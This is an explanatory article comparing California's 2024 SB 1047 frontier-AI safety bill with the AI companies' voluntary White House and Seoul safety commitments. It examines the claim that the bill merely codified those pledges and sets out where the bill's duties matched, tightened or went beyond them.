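# SB 1047 and AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

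## The bill, the pledges and the claim that joined them

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies training the largest AI models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

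Much of the argument over the bill concerned promises AI companies had already made. In July 2023, seven of them gave the White House voluntary safety commitments, and in May 2024 companies made more at an international AI summit in Seoul. Supporters of SB 1047 argued that the bill did little more than make those promises binding. Kohler and Klaus (2024) summarized the supporters' view shortly after the veto in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*: the bill was "merely formalizing voluntary commitments already agreed to by most developers".

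A voluntary commitment of this sort is a pledge, and a company faces no penalty for breaking it. Signatories are the companies that agreed to one or both sets of pledges. Codification means writing an existing practice or promise into law, making it a legal duty. Wiener used the verb "codifies" when the bill passed, and the word can mean several things.

### What the bill would have required

In the California legislature, the lawmaker who carries a bill is called its author, and the outside organisations that back it are called its sponsors. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk from AI; Economic Security California Action, whose director, Teri Olle, presented the bill as a check on large technology companies; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

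In the field, a "frontier model", the term in the bill's title, is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best models of its time. The bill's duties applied to "covered models". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic) at a cost above $100 million. It also included models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A state agency was to set the computing thresholds from 2027. No publicly released model had reached 10^26 operations by July 2024, according to Wiener, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

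Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and tampering and be able to shut it down. The developer would also have had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing and safeguards, and publish the protocol with redactions where necessary. The security duty mattered most for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General, California's chief law officer, who could also have sued. The bill protected employees who reported dangers, and it provided for CalCompute,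 a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

The bill set a high threshold for "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in ways that would be criminal for a person. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Several of the duties called for "reasonable care", the legal standard of what a careful developer would do in the circumstances. In a dispute, a court decides what that standard requires.

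### From the White House to the veto

The White House announced its agreement with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a client note from the law firm Jones Day, described the agreement as eight non-binding rules.

Wiener published his first outline, SB 294, less than two months later, on 13 September. It was an "intent bill", which puts an idea into print for comment but cannot yet move through the legislature. Wiener later called the outline detailed, but TIME found it light on details when it appeared. It was less than three pages long, set no computing threshold, and left open whether liability should fall on companies or individual staff.

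According to Senator Scott Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the outline would have required frontier companies to disclose which risks they were testing for, what they would do at signs of danger, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capacities. This is close to what the industry came to call a safety framework, a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The press release did not mention the White House pledges, made eight weeks earlier. It quoted Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, whom Wiener's team had consulted and who wanted labs to have "clear policies for looking for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities".

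SB 1047 followed on 7 February 2024. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) already contained capability testing, the power to shut a model down, and the safety and security protocol. This time Senator Scott Wiener's office did mention the pledges, noting in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that several developers had made voluntary commitments, including on cybersecurity and safety evaluations, and adding that experts remained worried about future models. But the release proposed to "codify" the best practice that would come out of a new federal consortium on AI measurement and evaluation, not the pledges. The Commerce Department launched that consortium the same day.

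The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. The bill's central requirements, on testing, shutdown and protocols, were in its original text, published about three months before the Seoul pledges, so they cannot have been drawn from those pledges. Wiener's office could in principle have borrowed from the pledges when amending the bill that summer.

The White House pledges came early enough to be a source for the bill, but the source Wiener named was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. KQED's *California lawmakers take on AI regulation with a host of bills* reported that he described the legislation as drawing heavily on the order, and both use the same 10^26 threshold. The White House had announced the pledges together with a plan for an executive order, so they may have influenced the bill indirectly. That would still not amount to the legislature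 enacting the pledges.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 29 votes to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The Legislature's formal findings, the opening clauses in which lawmakers explain why they are acting, do not mention either set of pledges. The closest link between company conduct and legal duty in the final text is an instruction to developers to consider "industry best practices", which refers to what companies do rather than what they have promised. The claim that SB 1047 codified the pledges comes from the campaign for the bill.

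### The claim as its supporters made it

The connection appeared in an official document before Wiener emphasized it. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote for a hearing on 2 April 2024, said that many companies had already committed to guidelines that "track with the bill's security and safety obligations". It quoted four of the White House commitments, on testing before release, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities. It concluded that the companies facing regulation had promised "similar safeguards". Nobody at the hearing stage was claiming that the commitments and the bill's obligations were identical.

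Wiener's own case in the spring rested on what companies were doing. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), published on 20 May, he wrote that many companies were already testing their models and that this testing "would substantially meet the requirements of SB 1047". Current testing shows that a company can do the work, while a pledge shows only that it was willing to commit publicly, though critics can hold the pledge against the company later if the testing stops.

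By summer the companies' promises had become more prominent in the debate. On 1 July Wiener replied to two prominent opponents of the bill, the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he wrote that the large labs the bill would cover "have already publicly committed to perform this safety testing", and he cited the White House commitments, in which they had agreed to take safety measures. He also responded to the prediction that companies would leave California, arguing that requiring them to do something they had already committed to do would not drive anyone out.

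The Seoul commitments became part of the argument in August. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, wrote to Wiener on 7 August to object that the bill addressed hypothetical risks and relied on standards that did not yet exist. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied on 11 August that developers of the largest models would have to test for catastrophic capabilities and take reasonable steps to mitigate any they found. He wrote that these requirements "comport with commitments" the biggest developers had made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit. He also cited the Seoul commitments, alongside draft federal guidance, as evidence that usable standards were emerging. In the same letter he gave his bluntest account of why pledges were not enough, writing that the public should not have to rely on "voluntary,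 unenforceable industry commitments".

Four professors who backed the bill, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, also cited the pledges, but they claimed less than Wiener would later that month. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, on 7 August 2024, they wrote only that large developers had committed to taking "many of the safety measures" in SB 1047. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice used the pledges to answer a group of House Democrats who doubted that the science of testing was ready. In *Setting the Record Straight*, an open letter from the same month, Gandhi argued that reasonable care in testing and reasonable precautions before release were things "many of the top labs have already agreed to do" under the White House commitments.

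On 21 August OpenAI, which had signed the White House pledges, came out against the bill and argued that Congress should regulate instead. Wiener answered the same day. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, he called SB 1047 a reasonable bill that "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", which he specified as testing their large models for catastrophic safety risk.

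A week later, Senator Scott Wiener's statement on the Assembly vote of 28 August omitted the qualification, describing SB 1047 as a measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, issued by his office after the final Senate vote, repeated the statement almost word for word.

The claim became broader as the bill neared the governor's desk. On 1 July and again on 21 August, Wiener tied the promise only to safety testing. On 11 August he added mitigation and used the phrase "comport with", which leaves room for a bill to go further than the pledges. His statement on passage covered the whole measure and named neither the commitments nor the duties that matched them. Press statements have to be short, and Wiener may have meant nothing more than he had written to Lofgren. But news coverage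 picked up the short version, as in Andrews's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, and a reader who saw only that version could easily conclude that SB 1047 contained nothing the companies had not promised.

### What "codifies" could mean

In its plainest sense, the claim is that the bill took the same duties and added legal force. *Governor Newsom* (2024), a petition to Newsom dating from 6 September, puts this most clearly. It calls the bill's expectations "strikingly similar" to the voluntary commitments and says that "the big difference is that now they would be held accountable". If the claim is right, the signatories had already agreed to do whatever is left of SB 1047 once the parts on lawsuits, penalties and reports to the state are removed.

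Wiener had claimed more than this as early as 1 July, when his letter to the two firms implied that SB 1047 was at least partly new. He wrote that the bill "clarifies what steps need to be taken" by developers, and that it makes "these and other important safety requirements a matter of law". Clarifying a duty changes what a company must do to satisfy it, and "other" requirements most naturally means ones that the pledges did not contain. The rest of the letter makes it hard to read "other" as referring to promises the companies had made elsewhere. A paragraph earlier, Wiener had described the bill as requiring a safety evaluation plus further precautions, such as the ability to shut down a model. He had then said that the labs were committed to "this safety testing", but not that they had promised a shutdown capability.

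Supporters often argued that the bill made vague promises precise. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the sponsors' website, presented the White House commitments as calling for "similar actions" and the bill as clarifying that developers must invest in basic precautions. These included testing before release and red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harmful things or reveal dangerous abilities. The White House's summary of one commitment, which promised internal and external security testing before release, did leave open which tests a company should run, how thorough they should be, and what should happen if the results were bad. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, and to hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

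But a vague promise does not commit anyone to a specific way of keeping it. Someone who has promised to exercise more can refuse to run five miles before breakfast without breaking that promise. Likewise, a company that signed a pledge to test its models could keep that pledge and still oppose the bill's testing requirements.

How precise the bill was is also debatable. The Judiciary Committee's staff called the March version "arguably overly vague" and noted how often it relied on reasonableness. Wiener promised to keep working on the wording, and later amendments changed a good deal of it, but the final text still relied on reasonable care and unreasonable risk. In his May letter, Wiener compared the bill's clarity with that of existing tort law, under which anyone injured by a model can already try to sue its developer. SB 1047 could well have been clearer than tort law without being much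 clearer than the pledges.

The remaining possibility is that codification meant setting a common minimum that would also bind companies that had promised nothing. Wiener's May letter suggests this reading, since he aimed to build on industry practice "to ensure all developers are taking these basic steps". The original White House agreement covered only the seven companies that signed it, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to any developer of a covered model that did business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The claim that the bill only required developers to keep their word would therefore be false for those that had made no pledge.

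This is slightly at odds with the July letter, in which Wiener treated the labs that the bill would cover and the labs that had made commitments as the same group. If so, the bill would not have extended the minimum to any additional labs when it took effect. Its value would have been in binding later entrants and in holding the signatories to promises that, as Wiener put it, "may shift and change as companies change leadership".

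## What the companies promised the White House and at Seoul

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration issued two documents about its agreement with the seven companies, a public fact sheet and *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The second lists the eight pledges the companies accepted, grouped under safety, security and trust. The list is longer and more carefully worded than the fact sheet, so it is the better guide to what the companies promised.

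| Pledge | What the companies undertook | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | "Commit to" internal and external testing | Major public releases of models in scope |
| 2. Information sharing | "Work toward" sharing; establish or join a forum | The forum "can facilitate" sharing |
| 3. Weight security | "Invest in" safeguards; restrict access; detect insider threats | Unreleased weights of models in scope |
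| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes, or extend existing bug bounties to AI | Systems in scope |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | Develop watermarks or records of origin, and tools to recognise a system's output | Audio and visual content only |
| 6. Public reporting | "Commit to publish reports" | Significant public releases of models in scope; some test results exempt |
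| 7. Research on societal risks | "Prioritize" research; "commit generally" to privacy, child protection and safety research | No measure of how much |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | "Agree to support" work on problems such as climate change and cancer | No measure of how much |

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. An outsider can tell whether a company has kept a commitment to publish a report for each significant release. But a company can keep a promise to invest in security by spending some money, and it would be hard to show that a company had failed to "prioritize" research. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that none of the eight pledges defined satisfactory conduct.

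The red-teaming pledge is still one of the more definite. The companies committed to a testing regime for all major public releases of new models in scope, drawing partly on independent experts. They promised "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a system making weapons easier to develop
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
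- the effects of connecting a system to tools, including control of physical equipment
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

The companies did not promise to act on the results of their safety tests in any particular way. Soon after the announcement, Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that no pledge required senior staff to see the test results before deciding on a release. They also noted that no pledge required outside experts to test the version about to be released, rather than an earlier one that might change in further training. The companies described safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", so they were partly promising to work out how to do the testing.

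The pledge on weight security goes further than the words "invest in" in its heading suggest. It commits each company to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, to run a "robust insider threat detection program", and to keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment. But the insider programme only has to match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guarded those badly could guard its weights badly too. The pledge also covers only unreleased weights, which leaves a company free to publish them. Ee and O'Brien noted that Meta had already done so with some of its most advanced models, that most of the other signatories were more reluctant, and that the companies had reached no common position.

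The information-sharing pledge firmly commits companies only to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards and best practices. That forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about emerging dangers, but a company could join and disclose nothing without breaking that commitment. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the White House announcement. The pledge does not oblige a company to tell a government about a particular model or accident.

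The public reporting pledge calls for reports on the safety evaluations a company conducted, significant limitations in the model's performance, its effects on societal risks, and the results of the adversarial testing used to judge whether it was fit to deploy. Companies may leave out evaluations of dangerous capabilities if they decide that publishing them would be irresponsible. Wang and colleagues found that public reporting was the only pledge that gave the public any way to verify compliance, and that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the rest.

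Several of the pledges sound firmer in the White House's fact sheet, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), than in the list of commitments itself. The fact sheet says the companies commit to sharing information, while the list says they commit to working toward it. The fact sheet also says they will test systems "before their release", while the list attaches red-teaming to major public releases without specifying when it happens. The fact sheet is probably fair on this point, because the list's reporting pledge mentions testing for fitness to deploy, which only makes sense before release. Finally, the fact sheet says the companies agree that model weights should be released only when they intend it and have considered the security risks. The list has no equivalent sentence.

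### Who signed, and for which models

Where the pledges of the first seven signatories mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. This excluded models already on the market and any new model that only equalled them. "Current" most naturally means July 2023, since the examples are models available then. If it instead means the frontier at the time of each release, a company could always trail the leader and never release a model covered by those pledges.

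Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They signed a different text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), whose model-specific pledges cover only models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company has produced. The scope presumably changed because several of the newcomers were not competing to build the world's most powerful model, and those pledges would have required almost nothing of them under the July scope.

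The September version also added qualifications. Companies would give attention to the listed risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", so a company making image software could reasonably skip the weapons tests. Red-teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law and contractual obligations. A new sentence stated that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Even so, some pledges suited some signatories poorly. Wang and colleagues give the example of securing model weights at companies that mostly do not develop models.

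Apple became the sixteenth signatory of the White House commitments on 26 July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), did not specify which version Apple had signed.

### How long the White House pledges were to last

In both versions, the companies "intend" the pledges to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Just before this statement, the July list describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime".

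The companies' list contains no more about regulation than those two sentences. They show that the signatories expected law to replace the pledges at some point and were willing to sign a document that anticipated this. They do not commit any company to support a bill or to accept that a future law should contain the same duties. Because the word "issues" is broad, the pledges would lapse whether a law on the same issues imposed much stricter duties or much weaker ones.

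The clause also does not specify whether state rules would count or only federal ones, or what would happen if a law covered only some of the same issues. SB 1047, for example, was confined to catastrophic risk and did not address watermarking or bias. If it had become law, it is unclear whether the pledges would have ended, ended in part, or carried on.

The administration made a much stronger statement in the preamble to the July document, calling the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and saying that managing the risks would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". But the preamble is the administration's own statement. It sets out what "the Biden-Harris Administration" will do, and the companies' list begins on a new page under its own title. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduced the list and the clause on duration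 on the company's website but left out the preamble. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion of new laws. Her comment was favorable to regulation but did not endorse any.

In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) similarly called the pledges "an important bridge to government action". The claim that the signatories promised in 2023 to accept binding rules relies on the government's description of the pledges, which goes further than the pledges themselves.

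Wang and colleagues note that nobody revoked the pledges when President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded.

### The Seoul commitments

The second set of pledges came ten months after the first, from a more international group of companies. The UK and South Korean governments, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the 16 signatories.

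Nine of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul had already signed the White House pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The law firm Freshfields thought it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies had taken part. Four more companies signed in February 2025, more than four months after Newsom's veto of SB 1047. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories in total.

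AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which begins by restating the eight White House pledges almost word for word as "current best practices". Companies such as xAI and Mistral therefore took on a version of them at Seoul, but without the list of risks to test for or the details on restricting access to weights. The scope was wider than in July 2023 because the signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so the commitments now also covered models that only equalled the best.

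The new material is in eight numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph I, signatories assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, unconditionally before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training. That phrase appears four times in the eight paragraphs, and each time someone, usually the company, must decide whether the duty applies. Signatories should also consider the results of outside evaluations, again as appropriate.

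Paragraph II requires each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models are to them. Paragraph III covers how the company will keep risks within those thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or securing its unreleased weights. Paragraph IV covers what the company will do if a model reaches a threshold, and it contains the strongest promise in either set of pledges. In the extreme, signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot apply mitigations to keep risks below the thresholds. None of the White House pledges would have obliged a company to hold a model back.

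Under paragraph V, signatories continually invest in getting better at the first four commitments. Under VI, they set up internal accountability and assign roles and sufficient resources. Under VII, they tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should share what they withhold with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, as appropriate. Under VIII, each company explains how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its models and its adherence to its own rules, so a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

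### Who decides when a risk is intolerable

The promise in paragraph IV depends on a threshold that each company sets for itself. Signatories should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government has to approve the result. Each company also judges whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the mitigations are good enough, since the text lets companies continue if "they assess" that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a company set its threshold at a model able to plan and carry out a biological attack with no human help, it could keep its promise and still release a model that made an attack much easier for an amateur.

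The signatories did accept some constraints. They should explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and define the thresholds so that it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. This matters because outsiders can then see if a company publishes an absurdly high threshold. But *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the placement of the thresholds and the adequacy of the mitigations "absolutely crucial" but hard to write commitments about. It also regrets that the text does not cover internal deployment, meaning a company's use of its own models before or without releasing them.

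At Seoul, the companies mostly promised to write rules. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set out the thresholds and procedures that paragraphs II to IV of the commitments relied on. *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, whose sister group was sponsoring SB 1047, likewise said the commitments amounted to agreeing to adopt policies of the kind Anthropic already had. It described such policies as useful but "voluntary and unenforceable".

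The companies also reserved the right to change course. Because the science is still developing, their approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve in the future", and they promised to publish any updates with their reasons. This is reasonable in principle, since a company that discovers a better test should use it. But the sentence refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", so on a literal reading even the promise not to deploy is an approach that could evolve. A company that raised a threshold after one of its models came close to it could plausibly argue that it had followed the agreed procedure, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

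The Seoul text has no clause keeping the commitments in force until regulation arrives. Some supporters discussed regulation in the UK government's announcement, but their comments were not part of the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation", and Christina Montgomery of IBM endorsed "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability".

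### The company frameworks in mid-2024

Of the 16 first signatories, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a detailed safety framework when they signed, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that researches the testing of frontier models. All three frameworks used thresholds of dangerous capability and included conditions for halting development or deployment.

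Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, with version 1.0 taking effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) limited it to catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling* explains that Anthropic would pause scaling (training more powerful models), delay deployment, or both if its models outgrew its ability to follow those procedures. Anthropic's announcement of the policy tied one commitment to a model's results in adversarial testing by experts, and contrasted this with "merely a commitment to perform red-teaming", which is roughly what the White House pledge was. Anthropic had not yet written the measures for the fourth level, and promised to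 do so before any model reached the third.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its score after mitigations was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. A model would score high if, for example, it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a biological or similar threat.

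Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a comparable threshold, for a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Although both companies had already done what Seoul asked, only OpenAI had a rule against deploying a model that reached roughly this level of danger. Google DeepMind set out graded levels of protection that "may be applied", and described its list of deployment measures as illustrative. The Effective Altruism Forum commentary called Google DeepMind's framework "weak and unambitious" and OpenAI's "insufficient".

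The other 13 signatories had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. When Wiener cited the Seoul commitments to Lofgren in August 2024, most signatories had not yet published the thresholds above which they would hold a model back. At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Anthropic had revised its own several times by the time it issued version 3.1 in April 2026.

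## Where the bill matched the pledges and where it differed

Section 22603 of the final bill contains a developer's safety duties, and section 22604 covers companies that operate large computing clusters. Some of these duties repeat what companies had promised the White House or agreed to in Seoul, others go further than those commitments, and a few have no real counterpart in either set.

| Duty in SB 1047 | Nearest pledge | Comparison |
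|---|---|---|
| Test for critical harms before release | Red-teaming (White House); risk assessment before deployment (Seoul) | Close match |
| Secure the model against theft | Weight security (both) | Close match, with a tougher attacker in mind |
| Write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol | Safety framework (Seoul) | Close match |
| Put senior staff in charge of compliance | Roles and responsibilities (Seoul) | Close match |
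| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | Promise not to develop or deploy (Seoul) | Same aim, but "unreasonable" risk replaces the company's own threshold |
| Make the protocol specific enough for a third party to check | Thresholds that someone can assess (Seoul) | Stricter |
| Keep test records that others could replicate | Public reports (White House) | Stricter on detail, weaker on publicity |
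| Test before using a model in-house | Nothing explicit | Stricter |
| Take account of modified copies | "Foreseeable use and misuse" (Seoul) | Stricter |
| Be able to shut the model down | None | New |
| Make a model's actions traceable to it | Watermarks on audio and images (White House), in small part | New |
| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | Explain outside involvement, "if at all" (Seoul) | New |
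| Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | None | New |

Developers would also have had to report to the Attorney General and respect whistleblower protections. None of the pledges required these measures, but both are enforcement provisions.

### Duties the companies had largely accepted

The bill and the pledges matched most closely on testing. The bill would have required a developer to assess, before releasing a covered model, whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The White House pledge already listed weapons and cyberattacks among the risks to test for, and the Seoul promise to assess severe risks before deployment was unconditional. A company that properly kept both pledges would have covered most of the assessment the bill required. The exceptions are nuclear weapons, which the White House list omits,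 and serious crimes by a model acting largely on its own, which the list addresses only through tool use and self-replication.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the June version, made the same comparison and found that the bill's risk assessments broadly aligned with procedures that developers "already claim to implement". The word "claim" leaves open whether developers actually implemented those procedures, and the finding covers only the risk assessments.

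The cybersecurity duty and the White House pledge on model weights also call for much of the same work, such as restricting access and guarding against theft. But the pledge's standard for insider threats is how a company protects its own trade secrets. The bill required protection appropriate to the risks, including from "advanced persistent threats", which it defined as skilled, well-resourced attackers who establish themselves inside a network to steal information or sabotage it. State intelligence services are the usual example. The bill also required developers to guard against tampering with the model and have their protections in place before training began.

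The bill's safety and security protocol corresponds to the safety framework that each Seoul signatory agreed to publish. In both cases the company writes its own document and is then supposed to follow it. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) stressed that developers would design the details themselves, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the bill prescribed no specific way to achieve adequate cybersecurity or carry out a shutdown. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed frameworks by mid-2024, so they already had something like a first draft of a protocol.

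The Seoul text arguably goes slightly further than the bill on publication. Under its exception for commercial secrets, a large enough benefit to society would in principle outweigh a trade secret. The bill let developers redact whatever was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, regardless of the public benefit, although the state could ask for the unredacted version.

The bill and the Seoul commitments also both let companies revise their rules. The bill would have required a developer's protocol to describe how the developer could modify it, and any material change would have had to be published within 30 days. Seoul signatories promised to publish updates and give their reasons. But a developer that loosened its protocol would still have had a legal duty to take reasonable care under the bill, while a Seoul signatory that raises its threshold only has to explain the change publicly.

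### Promises the bill made stricter

The bill required a protocol to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The nearest Seoul provision is only that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The difference matters for rules like the one in Google DeepMind's framework, which describes levels of protection that "may be applied". Nobody can tell whether a company has followed such a rule, because it allows the company either to apply the protection or not. OpenAI's rule against deploying any model that scored above medium after mitigations comes much closer to the bill's standard, although a third party would also need to know how OpenAI arrived at the score.

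The bill listed what a protocol had to contain, and without that list a protocol could have been worthless. In *Guide to SB 1047*, which covers the August text, the blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, pointed out that its bare definition of a protocol would fit a document in which Meta promised to laugh at safety, as long as the document also required Meta to do so.

The bill also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the procedure, and to keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. The White House pledge on public reporting has no comparable standard. A company can report that it tested a model for help with biological weapons and found little cause for concern, without revealing which questions it asked, which version it tested or how it scored the answers. thezvi wrongly told readers that the bill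 would make developers publish their test results. The final text required developers only to record and keep them, so the White House pledge goes further here by calling for companies to publish the results of adversarial testing.

The bill also differed from the pledges in when the testing duty began. The White House red-teaming pledge covers "major public releases". Under the bill, a developer had to test a model before using it for anything other than training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. A company that wanted its engineers to write software with a new model months before selling it had to finish the assessment and put safeguards in place first. The Seoul text does not explicitly cover such internal use.

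#### Modified copies

The bill extended a developer's duties to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and some copies fine-tuned too little to count as new covered models. The protocol had to describe how the developer's tests would assess the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include removing a model's safeguards. Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), a law firm's guide to the bill, summarized the duty as reasonable care against "foreseeable" downstream misuse. This wording is close to that of the Seoul text, under which companies should consider how well their mitigations work against foreseeable misuse. But neither set of pledges requires a company to test what happens when somebody retrains its model.

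Testing modified versions of a model matters most for companies that publish their weights. Brookings noted that a committed person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that tested only the version it released would learn little about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

As the bill stood in June, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy of its model until someone had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, nearly a third of the computing needed to reach the bill's main threshold. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that it was "not clear" that developers could guarantee safety for any amount of fine-tuning below that limit. OpenAI had reported that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The staff estimated this at roughly 200,000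 tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and compared it with a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training.

In the Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation complained that developers would face "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training of their model". The complaint overstates the final text, whatever its merits against earlier versions. Responsibility passed to anyone whose fine-tuning of a covered model exceeded both the computing threshold and $10 million in cost. The original developer had to take reasonable care but did not have to guarantee safety, and a harm counted only if the developer's own conduct had caused or materially enabled it.

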